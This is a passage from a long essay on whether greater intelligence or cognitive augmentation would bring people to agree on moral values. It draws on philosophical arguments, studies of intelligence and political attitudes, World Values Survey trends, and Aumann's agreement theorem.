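Someone who finds the conclusion monstrous can deny the second premise and then look for the difference. They may propose that it is worse to use a person as a means than to harm them as a side effect. Their opponent offers a case that seems to contradict this principle, and they refine it. After many rounds, both sides have a more careful theory and neither has conceded. Chalmers says such arguments typically lead "not to agreement but to sophisticated disagreement".

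New methods have not changed this. Philosophers now use formal logic, brain science and surveys of ordinary people's judgments, but to reach an ethical conclusion they must add a premise connecting the data to what people ought to do, and an opponent can reject that premise too. This weakens the case that augmented people would agree because they knew more science. Chalmers also thinks that disagreement about the big questions is about as common among the ablest philosophers as among the rest. This is his impression, not a finding based on measured ability, but it does not suggest that the ablest are converging.

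He considers several deeper explanations. When philosophers learn how to answer a kind of question, it tends to become part of a science, as happened with physics and psychology, so the hard questions remain in philosophy. Some disputes are only about words, though he finds this implausible for many questions about what people ought to do. Careers and loyalties also make people stubborn, but scientists have those too. He thinks each explanation may be partly right, but that none yet explains why philosophical questions are so hard to agree on.

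### No single answer, or not clever enough

One explanation Chalmers discusses for disagreement is that some questions have no objective answer. He compares objective truth to a magnet that draws opinions together, and says that without it we should not expect them to converge. He has some sympathy with this view of ethics. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes some philosophers who go further and respond to the lack of consensus by denying that philosophical questions have true or false answers.

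The other explanation is that the questions have answers but humans are not intelligent enough to find them. Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen defend this view, and Walker and Bostrom hold a similar one. Van Inwagen reasons that answering the big questions takes some minimum level of intelligence. Humans are probably not far above that level, or they would have made more progress. It would be a strange coincidence if they were exactly at it, so they are probably below it.

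Chalmers is not convinced that it would be too much of a coincidence for humans to be only just clever enough to answer philosophical questions. They already seem to be only just clever enough for a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions, which they answer slowly and with great effort. They may have crossed a threshold that brings many kinds of question within reach over time, possibly including philosophical ones. Chalmers sees no strong reason at present to think either that they have crossed it or that they have not. If they have not, he suggests that people could enhance their own intelligence or build artificial minds that exceed it.

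Whether enough intelligence would bring agreement on questions of value depends on a claim Chalmers defends elsewhere, that someone who knew all the basic empirical truths about nature and reasoned perfectly could work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones. An opponent can answer that even perfect reasoning cannot derive basic moral principles from truths about nature. If so, perfect reasoners could still start from different values, like Street's coherent eccentrics.

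The present disagreement among philosophers fits both explanations, and their opinions give weak support to each. Most are moral realists, which fits the idea that moral questions have answers, but 70 per cent of those who answered the question in the 2020 survey also thought two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

Augmentation could let researchers distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose several groups from different moral traditions became far more intelligent by different methods, then reconsidered the footbridge case without contact with one another. Researchers would also give them mathematical problems that no ordinary human had solved, to check that the augmentation had worked.

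If the groups solved the mathematics and also came to agree about the footbridge, with people who began on the other side changing their minds, limited intelligence would be the better explanation of today's disagreement. If they solved the mathematics but still divided over the footbridge much as philosophers do now, that would support the view that there is no single answer. They might also all agree that there is no single answer and be able to explain why, which is a kind of consensus few optimists have in mind.

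Continued disagreement would be harder to interpret than agreement, because someone could always claim that people would agree if they were even more intelligent. That claim would become less believable each time a large gain in intelligence let people solve hard problems in other fields but didn't reduce moral disagreement. For the test to be fair, people who make the claim would have to say in advance how large a gain should be enough to produce agreement.

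Agreement would not prove moral realism, since a shared human nature could also lead good reasoners to the same answer. The forum post *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* treats what humans would come to accept after hearing a great many arguments as an empirical question, separate from whether there is a moral truth.

Nobody can yet test whether augmented humans would agree on questions of value. Researchers can compare people within the ordinary range of intelligence, but this may not show whether moral disagreement comes from mistakes. If finding the answers takes a mind well beyond any human's, the most intelligent people alive would disagree about as much as everyone else, even if mistakes caused the disagreement.

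## Whether higher intelligence moves people towards the same values

Within the ordinary range of intelligence, researchers usually find that people who score higher on intelligence tests are, on average, slightly more liberal on social questions than people who score lower. But convergence means opinions becoming less spread out, and a whole population can become more liberal without its members becoming any more alike.

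### Averages and spread

Imagine a scale from the most traditional values to the most liberal, and a simple model of where each person falls on it:

V = a + bI + e

V is a person's position and I is their intelligence. The number b measures how far people's positions move with each unit of intelligence, a is a constant, and e covers everything else that shapes values, such as upbringing, religion and temperament. If e is unrelated to I, the variance of people's positions (their average squared distance from the mean) has two parts:

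Var(V) = b²Var(I) + Var(e)

The first part makes up a share r² of the total, where r is the correlation between intelligence and values.

If augmentation raises everyone's intelligence by the same amount, everyone's position moves by the same distance, changing the average but not the spread. If Anna was 30 points more liberal than Ben before augmentation, she is still 30 points more liberal afterwards.

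Suppose instead that augmentation makes everyone equally intelligent. Var(I) falls to zero and only the second part remains. The variance of values then falls by 4 per cent if r is 0.2, and by 25 per cent if r is 0.5. The distances between people shrink by less, because variance is a squared quantity. On a bell-shaped scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, two random people differ by 22.6 points on average. Equal intelligence would reduce this to 22.1 points at a correlation of 0.2, and to 19.5 at 0.5. Augmentation might also widen the differences in intelligence, for example if only some people could afford it. Doubling every gap in intelligence would raise the variance of values by 12 per cent at a correlation of 0.2.

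The calculation assumes that intelligence causes the difference in values, and that the relationship is linear and continues unchanged far beyond the intelligence of anyone now alive. It would fail if, as Walker suggested, minds of a different order could form concepts that no human has. It also assumes that augmentation does not change e, although more intelligent people might express their differences in temperament or background more fully.

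An optimist can reply that consensus only requires people to give the same answer, and many questions have only two answers. Suppose people favour legal euthanasia if they are above the midpoint of a scale, and the population is evenly split. If everyone moves up two standard deviations, 98 per cent will be in favour, though the distances between them won't have changed. If the correlation between intelligence and position on the scale is 0.2, that shift would take a rise of ten standard deviations in intelligence, or 150 IQ points, compared with 60 points if the correlation is 0.5.

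However, the same shift would open other disputes. A radical proposal that only 2 per cent of people had supported would now divide the population evenly. A uniform rise in intelligence would therefore replace some disagreements with others, except where opinion reaches a natural limit, as when someone already wants to abolish all slavery and cannot become much more opposed to it.

### Intelligence and social attitudes

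Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale studied 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970, who took intelligence tests at age 10 and answered questions about their social attitudes at 30. In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008), they report that the more intelligent children were less racist, more supportive of working women, more socially liberal and more trusting of democratic politics at 30. Educational qualifications accounted for part of the link, but occupational class did not account for any of it.

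They call the association strong, but it connects general intelligence with a common attitude inferred from many answers, which removes much of the noise in any single measure. The correlations for individual tests were lower. *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) lists correlations with racism of −0.23 and −0.19 for the two verbal tests, −0.15 for reasoning and −0.12 for short-term memory. Even the largest of these corresponds to only about 5 per cent of the variance.

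Onraet and colleagues also combined the results of other studies. Across 67 of them, with 84,017 participants, the average correlation between cognitive ability and right-wing attitudes was −0.20. Across 23 studies with 27,011 participants, the correlation with prejudice was −0.19. Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* that the figures varied a good deal with the attitude in question. They also cite a small positive correlation between cognitive ability and fiscal conservatism, meaning support for lower taxes and less government spending. On the assumptions above, squaring each correlation gives the share of the variance that would disappear if everyone had the same cognitive ability.

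| Attitude | Correlation with ability | Fall in variance if everyone were equally able |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | −0.30 | 9% |
| Ethnocentrism | −0.28 | 8% |
| Right-wing attitudes overall | −0.20 | 4% |
| Prejudice | −0.19 | 4% |
| Conservatism | −0.13 | 2% |
| Fiscal conservatism | +0.07 | 0.5% |

These figures are probably somewhat too low, because short tests and rough questionnaires make any real correlation look weaker. But a correlation of 0.2 would have to be more than three times as strong before making everyone equally able would remove even half the variance.

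One explanation of the link is that traditional rules and fixed ideas about groups save mental effort. Onraet and colleagues mention experiments in which people gave more conservative answers after drinking alcohol, under time pressure or while doing another task. If people hold traditional views partly to save mental effort, augmented people would need them less. Another possible explanation is that intelligent people are quicker to learn the views that schools and professional circles reward. In a society whose universities taught respect for hierarchy, the same quickness might make them more traditional. These explanations are hard to tell apart in studies from countries with mostly liberal universities.

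Most research on prejudice has asked about groups with little power. In the 2012 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, people with low scores on a vocabulary test were colder towards groups such as ethnic minorities and gay people, while people with high scores were colder towards Christian fundamentalists and big business. A survey that asked only about the first set of groups would have made it look as if higher ability reduces hostility in general.

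### Comparisons within families

A clever child is more likely than average to have educated parents, and may inherit their politics as well as their ability. Comparing siblings reduces this problem because they share a home. Edwards and colleagues compared siblings in more than 300 families, some with adopted children. The siblings took an IQ test at about 15 and answered questions about politics in their early thirties.

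Across the whole sample, people who were one standard deviation higher in IQ were 0.35 standard deviations further left on a combined political scale. Between siblings, the difference was 0.26. In the spread calculation, these correspond to 12 and 7 per cent of the variance. The sibling comparison also linked higher intelligence to social liberalism and lower authoritarianism. When the researchers adjusted for education and income, the estimates became too uncertain to establish an effect on the combined scale.

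They then used genetic scores that predict test performance. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so once researchers adjust for the parents' scores, the remaining differences between children's scores are close to random. This method found a larger effect on the combined scale, 0.54. But the sample was so small that the test had only a 40 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30, and weak tests tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Tobias Edwards acknowledged to PsyPost that the genes might also affect politics in ways that don't involve intelligence. He added that many clever people have believed stupid things, so the link does not show that liberal views are right.

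Identical twins allow a stricter comparison, because they share nearly all their genes as well as their home. Ruks, Kandler and colleagues (2026), in *Reconsidering the Relationship Between Intelligence and Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, related the intelligence of 6,144 German twins to their attitudes four years later. They found the usual link in the sample as a whole, but concluded from the identical twins that other causes had substantially inflated it. For authoritarianism, these causes included genes that influence both traits. For social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others, the main one was the twins' shared environment.

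Comparing identical twins can also hide a real effect. Identical twins' scores usually differ little, so random errors in testing make up much of the difference. Ruks and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for such errors, but their paper is a preprint, and its conclusion needs checking in other countries.

Schooling raises the same difficulty. Eftedal, Kleppesto and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism*, used twins to examine why people with more education are less authoritarian. Petrova (2026), in *How a twin study untangled the surprising roots of authoritarian political beliefs*, reports that schooling may explain part of the link, but that most of it has other causes. If the same holds for intelligence, the percentages in the table overstate the effect of making people equally able.

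### Moral dilemmas and personal priorities

Political attitudes mix values with beliefs about society. Moral dilemmas specify more of the facts, so they may better show how reasoning relates to moral judgment. In *Reasoning supports utilitarian resolutions to moral dilemmas across diverse measures* (2021), Indrajeet Patil and colleagues report eight studies of people's willingness to harm one person to save several.

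People can accept such a sacrifice because they care about the total result or because they feel little concern about causing harm. To separate the two, the researchers compared dilemmas in which harming someone would produce the best result with dilemmas in which it would not. Suppose U is the strength of a person's tendency to favour the best result, and D is their tendency to reject harm when U does not decide the matter. A standard model then gives the following probabilities of rejecting the harm:

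- when harm would not produce the best result: U + (1 − U)D
- when harm would produce the best result: (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second from the first gives U. Suppose Elena and Farid each reject the harm in 40 per cent of the cases where it would do the most good. In the other cases, Elena rejects it 90 per cent of the time and Farid 50 per cent. Elena's U is 0.5 and her D is 0.8, while Farid's U is 0.1 and his D is about 0.44. They reject sacrificing one person to save several equally often, but Elena cares much more about both the result and the harm.

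Patil and colleagues found that people who reasoned better, or were more inclined to deliberate, had a stronger preference for the best overall result but were no less concerned about harm. This is some evidence that reasoning moves people in a particular moral direction without making them callous. But it is a difference in averages, and professional philosophers remain divided over the footbridge case after years of practice in reasoning. People who prefer to save more lives can also disagree about what makes those lives go well, as Carla and Dev do.

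If intelligence drew people towards one set of values, we might expect very intelligent people to have similar values. David Lubinski, David Schmidt and Camilla Benbow (1996) followed about 200 people who had scored in the top 1 per cent for intellectual ability as adolescents. At 13 and again at 33, the participants completed the same questionnaire, which asked them to rank theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious concerns.

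The participants had different priorities at 13, and these tended to persist, with some changes, over the next 20 years. High ability and two decades of experience did not lead them to rank the questionnaire's six concerns the same way. The questionnaire forces people to choose between these concerns, so it measures what they care about most, and two people may put different concerns first while agreeing that both matter. This fits the idea that augmented people could agree about right and wrong sooner than about how to spend their lives.

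### When ability moves people in opposite directions

Rafael Ahlskog, a political scientist at Uppsala University, studied Swedish fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958. He compared their genetic scores for cognitive performance with their answers to 12 questions about taxes, welfare and the role of government. The scores had practically no average effect on economic views, because two large opposing effects cancelled out (Petrova 2026, *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left or right*).

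Ahlskog found that a higher score moved people from poorer families to the left and people from affluent families to the right. He attributes this to cognitive ability helping people work out which policies suit the class they grew up in. The pattern remained after he adjusted for the twins' own income and education as adults. On social questions such as immigration and animal rights, where people had less to gain from taking their own class's side, higher scores went with less conservative views whatever the twins' family background.

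The spread calculation changes if this pattern holds. Suppose each standard deviation of ability moves people from affluent homes 0.1 standard deviations to the right and people from poor homes 0.1 to the left. If augmentation raised everyone's ability by three standard deviations, the gap between the two groups would grow by 0.6 standard deviations, as people who already disagreed about taxes became better at seeing what they stood to lose. The twins grew up while Sweden was building its welfare state and class dominated its politics, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

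Political knowledge might separate people in a similar way. In the Minnesota Twin Study, genetic differences accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in social and political conservatism among the best-informed fifth of participants, but 29 per cent among the less informed half. People who understand what the parties stand for may find it easier to choose views that suit their temperament. These percentages are shares of the variation within each group, so they don't show that the best-informed participants disagreed more. But they suggest that information alone would not make people with different temperaments agree.

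*Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* (2024) found that people with higher cognitive ability expressed more hostility towards political opponents and more favouritism towards political allies. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an answer that comes quickly to mind, did not predict greater hostility. The paper suggests that people with higher ability know more about politics and so recognise more easily which groups oppose their worldview, but its data could not test this explanation. If it is correct, an implant that improved memory might increase political hostility, while a tool that encouraged people to check their first reactions might not.

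### Do numerate people polarise more?

Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether people use their reasoning ability to defend views they already hold. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which first appeared in 2013, they asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of results. In one version, the table showed how patients fared with and without a new skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
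|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Many people see that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works. The correct method is to compare proportions. The rash improved in 75 per cent of patients who used the cream and 84 per cent of those who did not, so patients did better without it. For some participants, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. People who were good with numbers did better on both versions.

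Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about gun control. It showed how many cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public had seen crime rise or fall. Liberals did better when the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better when the correct answer was that it increased crime. Having a correct answer that suited their politics raised people's chance of getting it right by about 25 percentage points among those who were poor with numbers and about 45 points among those who were good with them.

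Kahan concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively. They accepted a first impression if it suited them, and worked out the proportions and found the error only if it didn't. This would be a serious problem for the claim that augmentation ends derivative disagreements. If Anna and Ben each check only the studies of euthanasia that they dislike, being better at mathematics could make them disagree more about the facts.

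Later research has made this result much less certain. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find the effect in a preregistered replication, in which researchers commit to their analysis before they collect the data. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. Before these studies, Kahan and Ellen Peters had used new data to defend the original finding against another failed replication. The 2021 and 2023 studies are stronger evidence against the claim that ability makes the bias worse than against the claim that the bias exists.

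Motives are also hard to distinguish from prior beliefs. Someone who has read many studies suggesting that gun bans reduce crime has some reason to double-check a table suggesting the opposite, whether or not they want the bans to work. Numeracy is also only a small part of what augmentation might improve. But the optimist needs evidence that ability removes bias, and failing to find that ability increases bias does not provide it.

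### A moral Flynn effect

Intelligence test scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The largest gains were on tests of abstract reasoning, such as finding the pattern in a series of shapes. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker proposed that a "moral Flynn effect" accompanied the rise in scores. He thinks abstract reasoning helps people step back from their own point of view and consider how an act looks to its victim.

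Someone who says their interests count because they are theirs has to explain why another person can't say the same. Once people notice this, they find it harder to defend cruelty towards other races, women or foreigners. Pinker also cites evidence, including findings by Deary, Batty and Gale, that more intelligent people commit less violent crime, cooperate more in experimental games and hold more liberal views. He argues that people's growing ability to think abstractly helped reduce violence and expand rights in the twentieth century.

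Rising IQ scores might explain only a small part of the growth in Americans' approval of marriage between black and white people, which Gallup measured at 4 per cent in 1958 and 94 per cent in 2021. If attitudes follow a bell-shaped curve with a constant spread, the average attitude moved by about 3.3 standard deviations. At three points a decade, IQ scores would have risen by 19 points, or about 1.3 standard deviations. If the correlation between intelligence and attitudes is 0.2, that rise predicts a shift in attitudes of 0.25 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the actual shift. Even a correlation of 0.5 would explain only about a fifth of it.

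Pinker could answer that comparisons between individuals miss the effect of arguments on a whole society. A few people think of a good argument against racial laws, others understand and repeat it, and eventually people with no gift for abstraction accept its conclusion. A modest rise in ability could then change values far more than the calculation suggests. But desegregation, court rulings, television and pressure from activists also affected the whole society, so we can't infer from the size of the change how much of it was due to reasoning. It is also unclear how much of the improvement in test scores reflects a general rise in intelligence and how much reflects schooling and practice with abstract puzzles.

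American attitudes to interracial marriage show that a deeply divided society can reach consensus on a moral question within a lifetime. But the United States has become more divided in other ways. In American National Election Studies data, the political distance between groups of like-minded citizens grew between 2008 and 2020.

### Explaining the liberal trend

Michael Huemer uses history to argue for moral realism in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016). He observes that over the past few centuries, many societies have turned against slavery, torture, conquest and the subordination of women, and come to accept democracy. He calls these changes liberal because they reflect the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to needless coercion. The changes are consistent with one another even though they happened in many places and on many subjects.

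Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people can gradually recognise this. Self-interest and custom distort everyone's moral judgment, but less biased people notice injustices and argue against them. As their society improves, the next generation starts with fewer biases and can notice more. He argues that genetic evolution is too slow to explain such rapid change, and that it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated cultural accidents had all pushed in the same direction. If Huemer is right, augmentation should speed up a process that is already bringing people's values closer together.

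Jeroen Hopster accepts that a broad liberal shift has occurred but thinks anti-realists can explain it better. In *Explaining Historical Moral Convergence* (2020), he points to socialisation, the spread of similar technologies and economies, lessons from historical disasters, and the need for norms that help large, connected societies cooperate. People also notice inconsistencies in their own views. Someone who believes in equal rights for all men may realise they have no good reason to exclude women, and this can happen whether or not there is a moral truth to discover.

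That part of Hopster's explanation helps the optimists' case, because augmented people should be better at noticing inconsistencies. His other causes help it less, because if trade and similar jobs made people's values alike, the values would stay alike only while those conditions lasted.

Forethought offers three explanations for why people's values have become more similar. The first is that liberal values happened to spread across the world, and other values could have spread instead. Modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, or more authoritarian if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. The second is that post-industrial economies favour liberal societies. Forethought expects this advantage to disappear if AI leaves human labour without economic value. The third is that globalisation rewards conformity, since countries with similar values find it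 easier to trade and avoid war. None of these causes would necessarily continue to make values more similar once people became more intelligent.

Forethought also questions how we recognise moral progress. People alive now grew up with modern values, so history naturally seems to them to have been moving towards better values. A total utilitarian might see a more mixed record and regret the fall in family size. If American women had continued to have at least four children each on average, the United States would now have more than a billion people, and many of the additional people might have had good lives. The utilitarian would also count the growth of imprisonment and factory farming as serious losses.

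Huemer can reply that he doesn't need every change to be an improvement, only a liberal pattern too broad to be an accident. But the pattern depends partly on which issues he selects. Concern for prisoners and farm animals seems to follow from opposition to needless suffering, yet people have allowed the prison and animal farming industries to grow enormously while liberal values spread.

### National values since 1981

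The World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples of people in waves since 1981, is the main source of evidence on whether values around the world are becoming more alike. Forethought cites it as evidence that as societies industrialise and then move into a knowledge-based economy, people tend to become more secular and to put more weight on self-expression. Comparing the spread of values between countries, rather than the direction of change, gives a different picture.

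The comparison covers 76 countries and 406,185 people between 1981 and 2022. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions that appeared in every wave. They diverged most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. The standard deviation of national averages grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether it is important for children to be obedient.

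Australia and Pakistan illustrate the change. In each country's first survey, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the latest wave, the share had fallen to 18 per cent in Australia and risen to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

Other countries' values moved in the same direction but still became less alike. In Canada, the average rating of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between 2000 and 2020. In Hong Kong, it rose from 0.29 to 0.44. The gap between them grew by half, even though income per person roughly doubled in both places, from about $25,000 to about $50,000.

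The survey doesn't measure intelligence, and national averages leave out disagreement between people in the same country, which is where most disagreement occurs. That disagreement grew in some countries and shrank in others, with no general trend. The results also depend on the 40 questions, and a set that asked about slavery or democracy might show less divergence. Still, national values did not converge, even though education expanded in much of the world during these decades and people had far more contact with other cultures.

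An optimist might say that some countries are ahead of others on the same path. If two countries follow that path 30 years apart, the gap between them will grow while the first is changing quickly, then shrink as the second catches up. Divergence slowed over the period, which gives this view some support. Among 33 countries with data from each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear further change in the 2010s. Neighbouring countries also became more alike, so values may be converging within regions first.

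But on the seven questions where countries diverged most, average opinion in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more liberal, while in Asia and Africa it barely changed. If the rest of the world were following the West, opinion in Asia and Africa should have begun to move in the same direction.

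## Whether discussion between good reasoners ends in agreement

Optimists about augmentation imagine people who discuss their differences, but people who answer the World Values Survey rarely talk to respondents on other continents. Economists have proved that honest, perfectly rational people who begin with the same assumptions cannot knowingly keep disagreeing. The proof is about probabilities, so it supports the optimists' view only if moral opinions are like estimates of a fact.

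### Two studies of one law

Suppose Anna and Ben both give even odds that a law permitting euthanasia would do harm by putting pressure on old people. Ben then reads a study whose results are three times as likely if the law does harm as if it doesn't. Anna reads a different study, whose results are twice as likely if the law does no harm. To update, each multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence:

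- Ben: 1:1 × 3:1 = 3:1, or 75 per cent
- Anna: 1:1 × 1:2 = 1:2, or 33 per cent
- both, after they swap studies: 1:1 × 3:1 × 1:2 = 3:2, or 60 per cent

The last line assumes that the studies are independent, so that neither repeats the other's data. If Anna and Ben each know that the other began at even odds and has read one such study, they don't need to swap studies, because when Ben says "75 per cent", Anna can work out how strong his evidence was.

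Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a general result of this kind. Two people must assign the same probability to a claim if:

- they have a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities before either received private evidence;
- they update those probabilities correctly;
- their current probabilities are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

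The proof runs as follows. If Ben's 75 per cent is common knowledge, both know that their actual situation is one of a certain set, and Ben would say 75 per cent in every situation in that set. The probability of harm across the whole set must then be 75 per cent. If Anna would say 33 per cent in every situation in the same set, the probability across the set must also be 33 per cent, which is impossible because a common prior gives the set only one probability of harm.

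One of Aumann's examples shows that the third condition is stricter than it seems. In a version with cards, someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the card is a 1 or a 4. Gita learns only whether it is in the lower pair or the upper pair, and Hugo learns only whether it is the 4. The card is a 1, so Gita puts the probability of the claim at one half, while Hugo, who has ruled out the 4, puts it at one third. They disagree even though each could have predicted the other's answer.

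They can still reach agreement by talking. Gita says "one half". Hugo learns nothing from this, because she would have said it whatever the card was. Hugo says "one third", so Gita learns that the card isn't the 4. She repeats "one half". Hugo can now rule out the 3, because if the card were the 3, Gita would know it by now and would have said zero. He moves to one half.

### How long they would have to talk

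Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that such exchanges always end in agreement after a finite number of steps if there are finitely many things each person might have learned. They also showed that, for any number of steps, there are cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting opinions until they agree at the last step.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis later proved, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), that almost any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people. The only exception is an exchange in which one person claims to be certain and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, the two people keep agreeing on 25 per cent and then both jump to 75. So a deadlock between two augmented people doesn't show that either is irrational, and they may still change their minds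 after they agree.

People who agree may also have missed what they could learn by pooling their evidence. Suppose Gita and Hugo each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the two coins match. Both put the chance at 50 per cent, and hearing the other's estimate gives neither a reason to change their own, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis say such cases are rare. If the coins were slightly biased towards heads, for instance, each person could work out the other's result from their exact estimate. But people seldom state moral opinions to the nearest percentage point, so they would do better to exchange their reasons than their conclusions.

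Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, suspected that real people fail to agree because the conversation would take too long. He found that it need not. According to Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, the number of messages needed is at most of the order of

1 / (δε²)

where ε is how close the two estimates must come and δ is the chance of failure that the parties will accept. To come within 10 percentage points with a 90 per cent chance of success, the formula gives 1,000, multiplied by some constant. The number doesn't depend on how much each person knows, so two people with vast memories would need no more messages than two people with small ones. The calculations behind each message are much harder. Aaronson's method for imitating perfect reasoners takes an impractical amount of computing, though that amount doesn't grow with their knowledge either.

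Suppose Bob puts the chance of some event at 5 per cent and Alice tells him she puts it at 90. If both meet Aumann's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90 per cent on average, perhaps a little higher or lower depending on what else he knows. In ordinary conversation, most people would be surprised if a friend moved even to 15. Augmentation might bring people closer to Aumann's ideal by making them better at updating and at working out what others know, but it would not by itself give them a common prior, which is one of his conditions.

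### The same probability and different verdicts

Anna and Ben now agree that the law has a 60 per cent chance of doing harm. Suppose Ben opposes a law of this kind if the chance is above 50 per cent, and Anna only if it is above 70. Ben still opposes the law and Anna still supports it, even though discussion has ended their disagreement about the facts.

If Ben and Anna had swapped thresholds, both would have changed sides. Ben would have opposed the law at 75 per cent and accepted it at 60, while Anna would have accepted it at 33 per cent and opposed it at 60. An opinion poll would have shown one person for the law and one against, both before and after.

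The thresholds reflect values. Let H be how bad the harm would be, and B how much good the law would do if it turned out harmless. Someone who weighs the two should condemn the law when the probability of harm is above B / (B + H). Ben's threshold of 50 per cent means he gives the harm and the benefit equal weight. Anna's 70 per cent means she gives the benefit about 2.3 times as much weight as the harm. Aumann's theorem concerns only the probability, so Anna and Ben can still disagree about the ratio of B to H after the most rational conversation possible.

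### When the theorem covers moral beliefs

Moral realists can reply that the ratio is also a matter of fact. If there is a truth about how much an old person's freedom from pressure matters compared with a dying person's relief, Anna and Ben are both estimating it. If they had a common prior over the possible moral truths, they could not knowingly disagree about the ratio any more than about the studies. The theorem would then apply to the whole dispute, and good reasoners who talked for long enough would agree on the law.

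The theorem covers much less on other views of morality. If moral judgments are attitudes, as non-cognitivists think, Ben's condemnation can't be true or false, so it has no probability and the theorem doesn't apply to it. If subjectivists are right, "the law is wrong" is about the speaker's preferences. Anna and Ben might then agree, as the theorem requires, that Ben would almost certainly condemn the law after ideal reflection and that Anna almost certainly wouldn't, and still oppose each other over it.

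Realists also need the common prior, and it is unclear where people would get one. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. In an argument that Aaronson retells, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson trace differences in priors back to birth. If two people's priors differ because they had different teachers, they had the same prior before meeting those teachers and have since learned different things. If the difference goes back to their genes, each should ask why an accident of conception makes their own prior better.

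Aaronson nonetheless rejects the assumption that people share a prior. He says that Sunday school lessons help to set five-year-olds' priors, rather than leading them to update a shared prior over the world's religions. He thinks that a person's prior is part of who they are. Someone can calculate what they would believe with another person's prior without wanting to believe it. He concludes only that there may be more than one rational prior, not that all priors are equally rational.

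His position seems stronger for ethics than for most subjects. A weather forecaster with a bad prior will keep getting rain wrong and eventually notice. It is hard to say what would similarly correct someone whose prior probability that animals matter is close to zero. An intuition might, but only if the person already treats intuitions as evidence.

### Reading the same evidence differently

Optimists also reply that priors should stop mattering once people have seen enough evidence. In the standard model, two people with very different priors who watch the same long series of results end up agreeing, provided they know how likely each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

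*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) argues that this conclusion depends heavily on the proviso. In its example, a university president has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with five articles in it will impress her more than one with three, but a candidate with 2,000 would make her start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. People learn how reliable their evidence is while learning from it, and two people may do so differently.

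Suppose Anna and Ben both expect about 70 per cent of studies to report harm if the euthanasia law is harmful, and about 30 per cent if it isn't. Thousands of studies are published, and 60 per cent report harm, a figure neither expected. Anna thinks a harmful law is nine times as likely as a harmless one to produce that figure. Ben suspects that researchers look harder for harm than for its absence, and thinks the figure is equally likely either way. If both start from even odds, Anna ends up 90 per cent confident that the law is harmful, and Ben stays at 50 per cent. More studies won't bring them closer, because they will only confirm the 60 per cent figure, which neither disputes.

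The evidence in this example is a surprise, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that disagreement can last without one. However small people's doubts about how to read the evidence, some pattern of doubts will leave each person almost certain that they will eventually learn the truth and that their beliefs will still differ significantly from other people's in the long run. Other patterns don't prevent agreement. In the paper's main example, disagreement persists if people's doubts about unlikely readings fade slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and disappears if they fade fast, as in a bell curve.

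They also found that when doubts are small, people's beliefs can stay very close for long periods before they separate. Early evidence settles the broad question, and later evidence concerns finer points that people interpret differently. A century of growing agreement among augmented people would therefore be weaker evidence of lasting consensus than it seemed.

Moral evidence seems especially prone to this problem. Anna and Ben can both learn that most people feel horror at a lethal injection, and that the horror fades in doctors who give many of them. Ben may conclude that the doctors have grown callous, and Anna that they have overcome a prejudice. Better reasoning would make each of them weigh the observation more carefully, but they would need some shared idea of what moral perception is like before better reasoning could bring them to agree.

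### Deferring to the average

Very rational people might reach consensus more directly. Knowing that their peers reason as well as they do, they might treat their own moral intuitions as weak evidence and adopt the average view. On population ethics, for example, everyone could accept the result of an annual survey. Their intuitions would still differ, but their considered beliefs would be the same, and so might their actions.

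The argument for deference is that another person's opinion contains information, so ignoring it means discarding evidence. Cowen and Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), call that opinion a powerful summary of everything the person knows.

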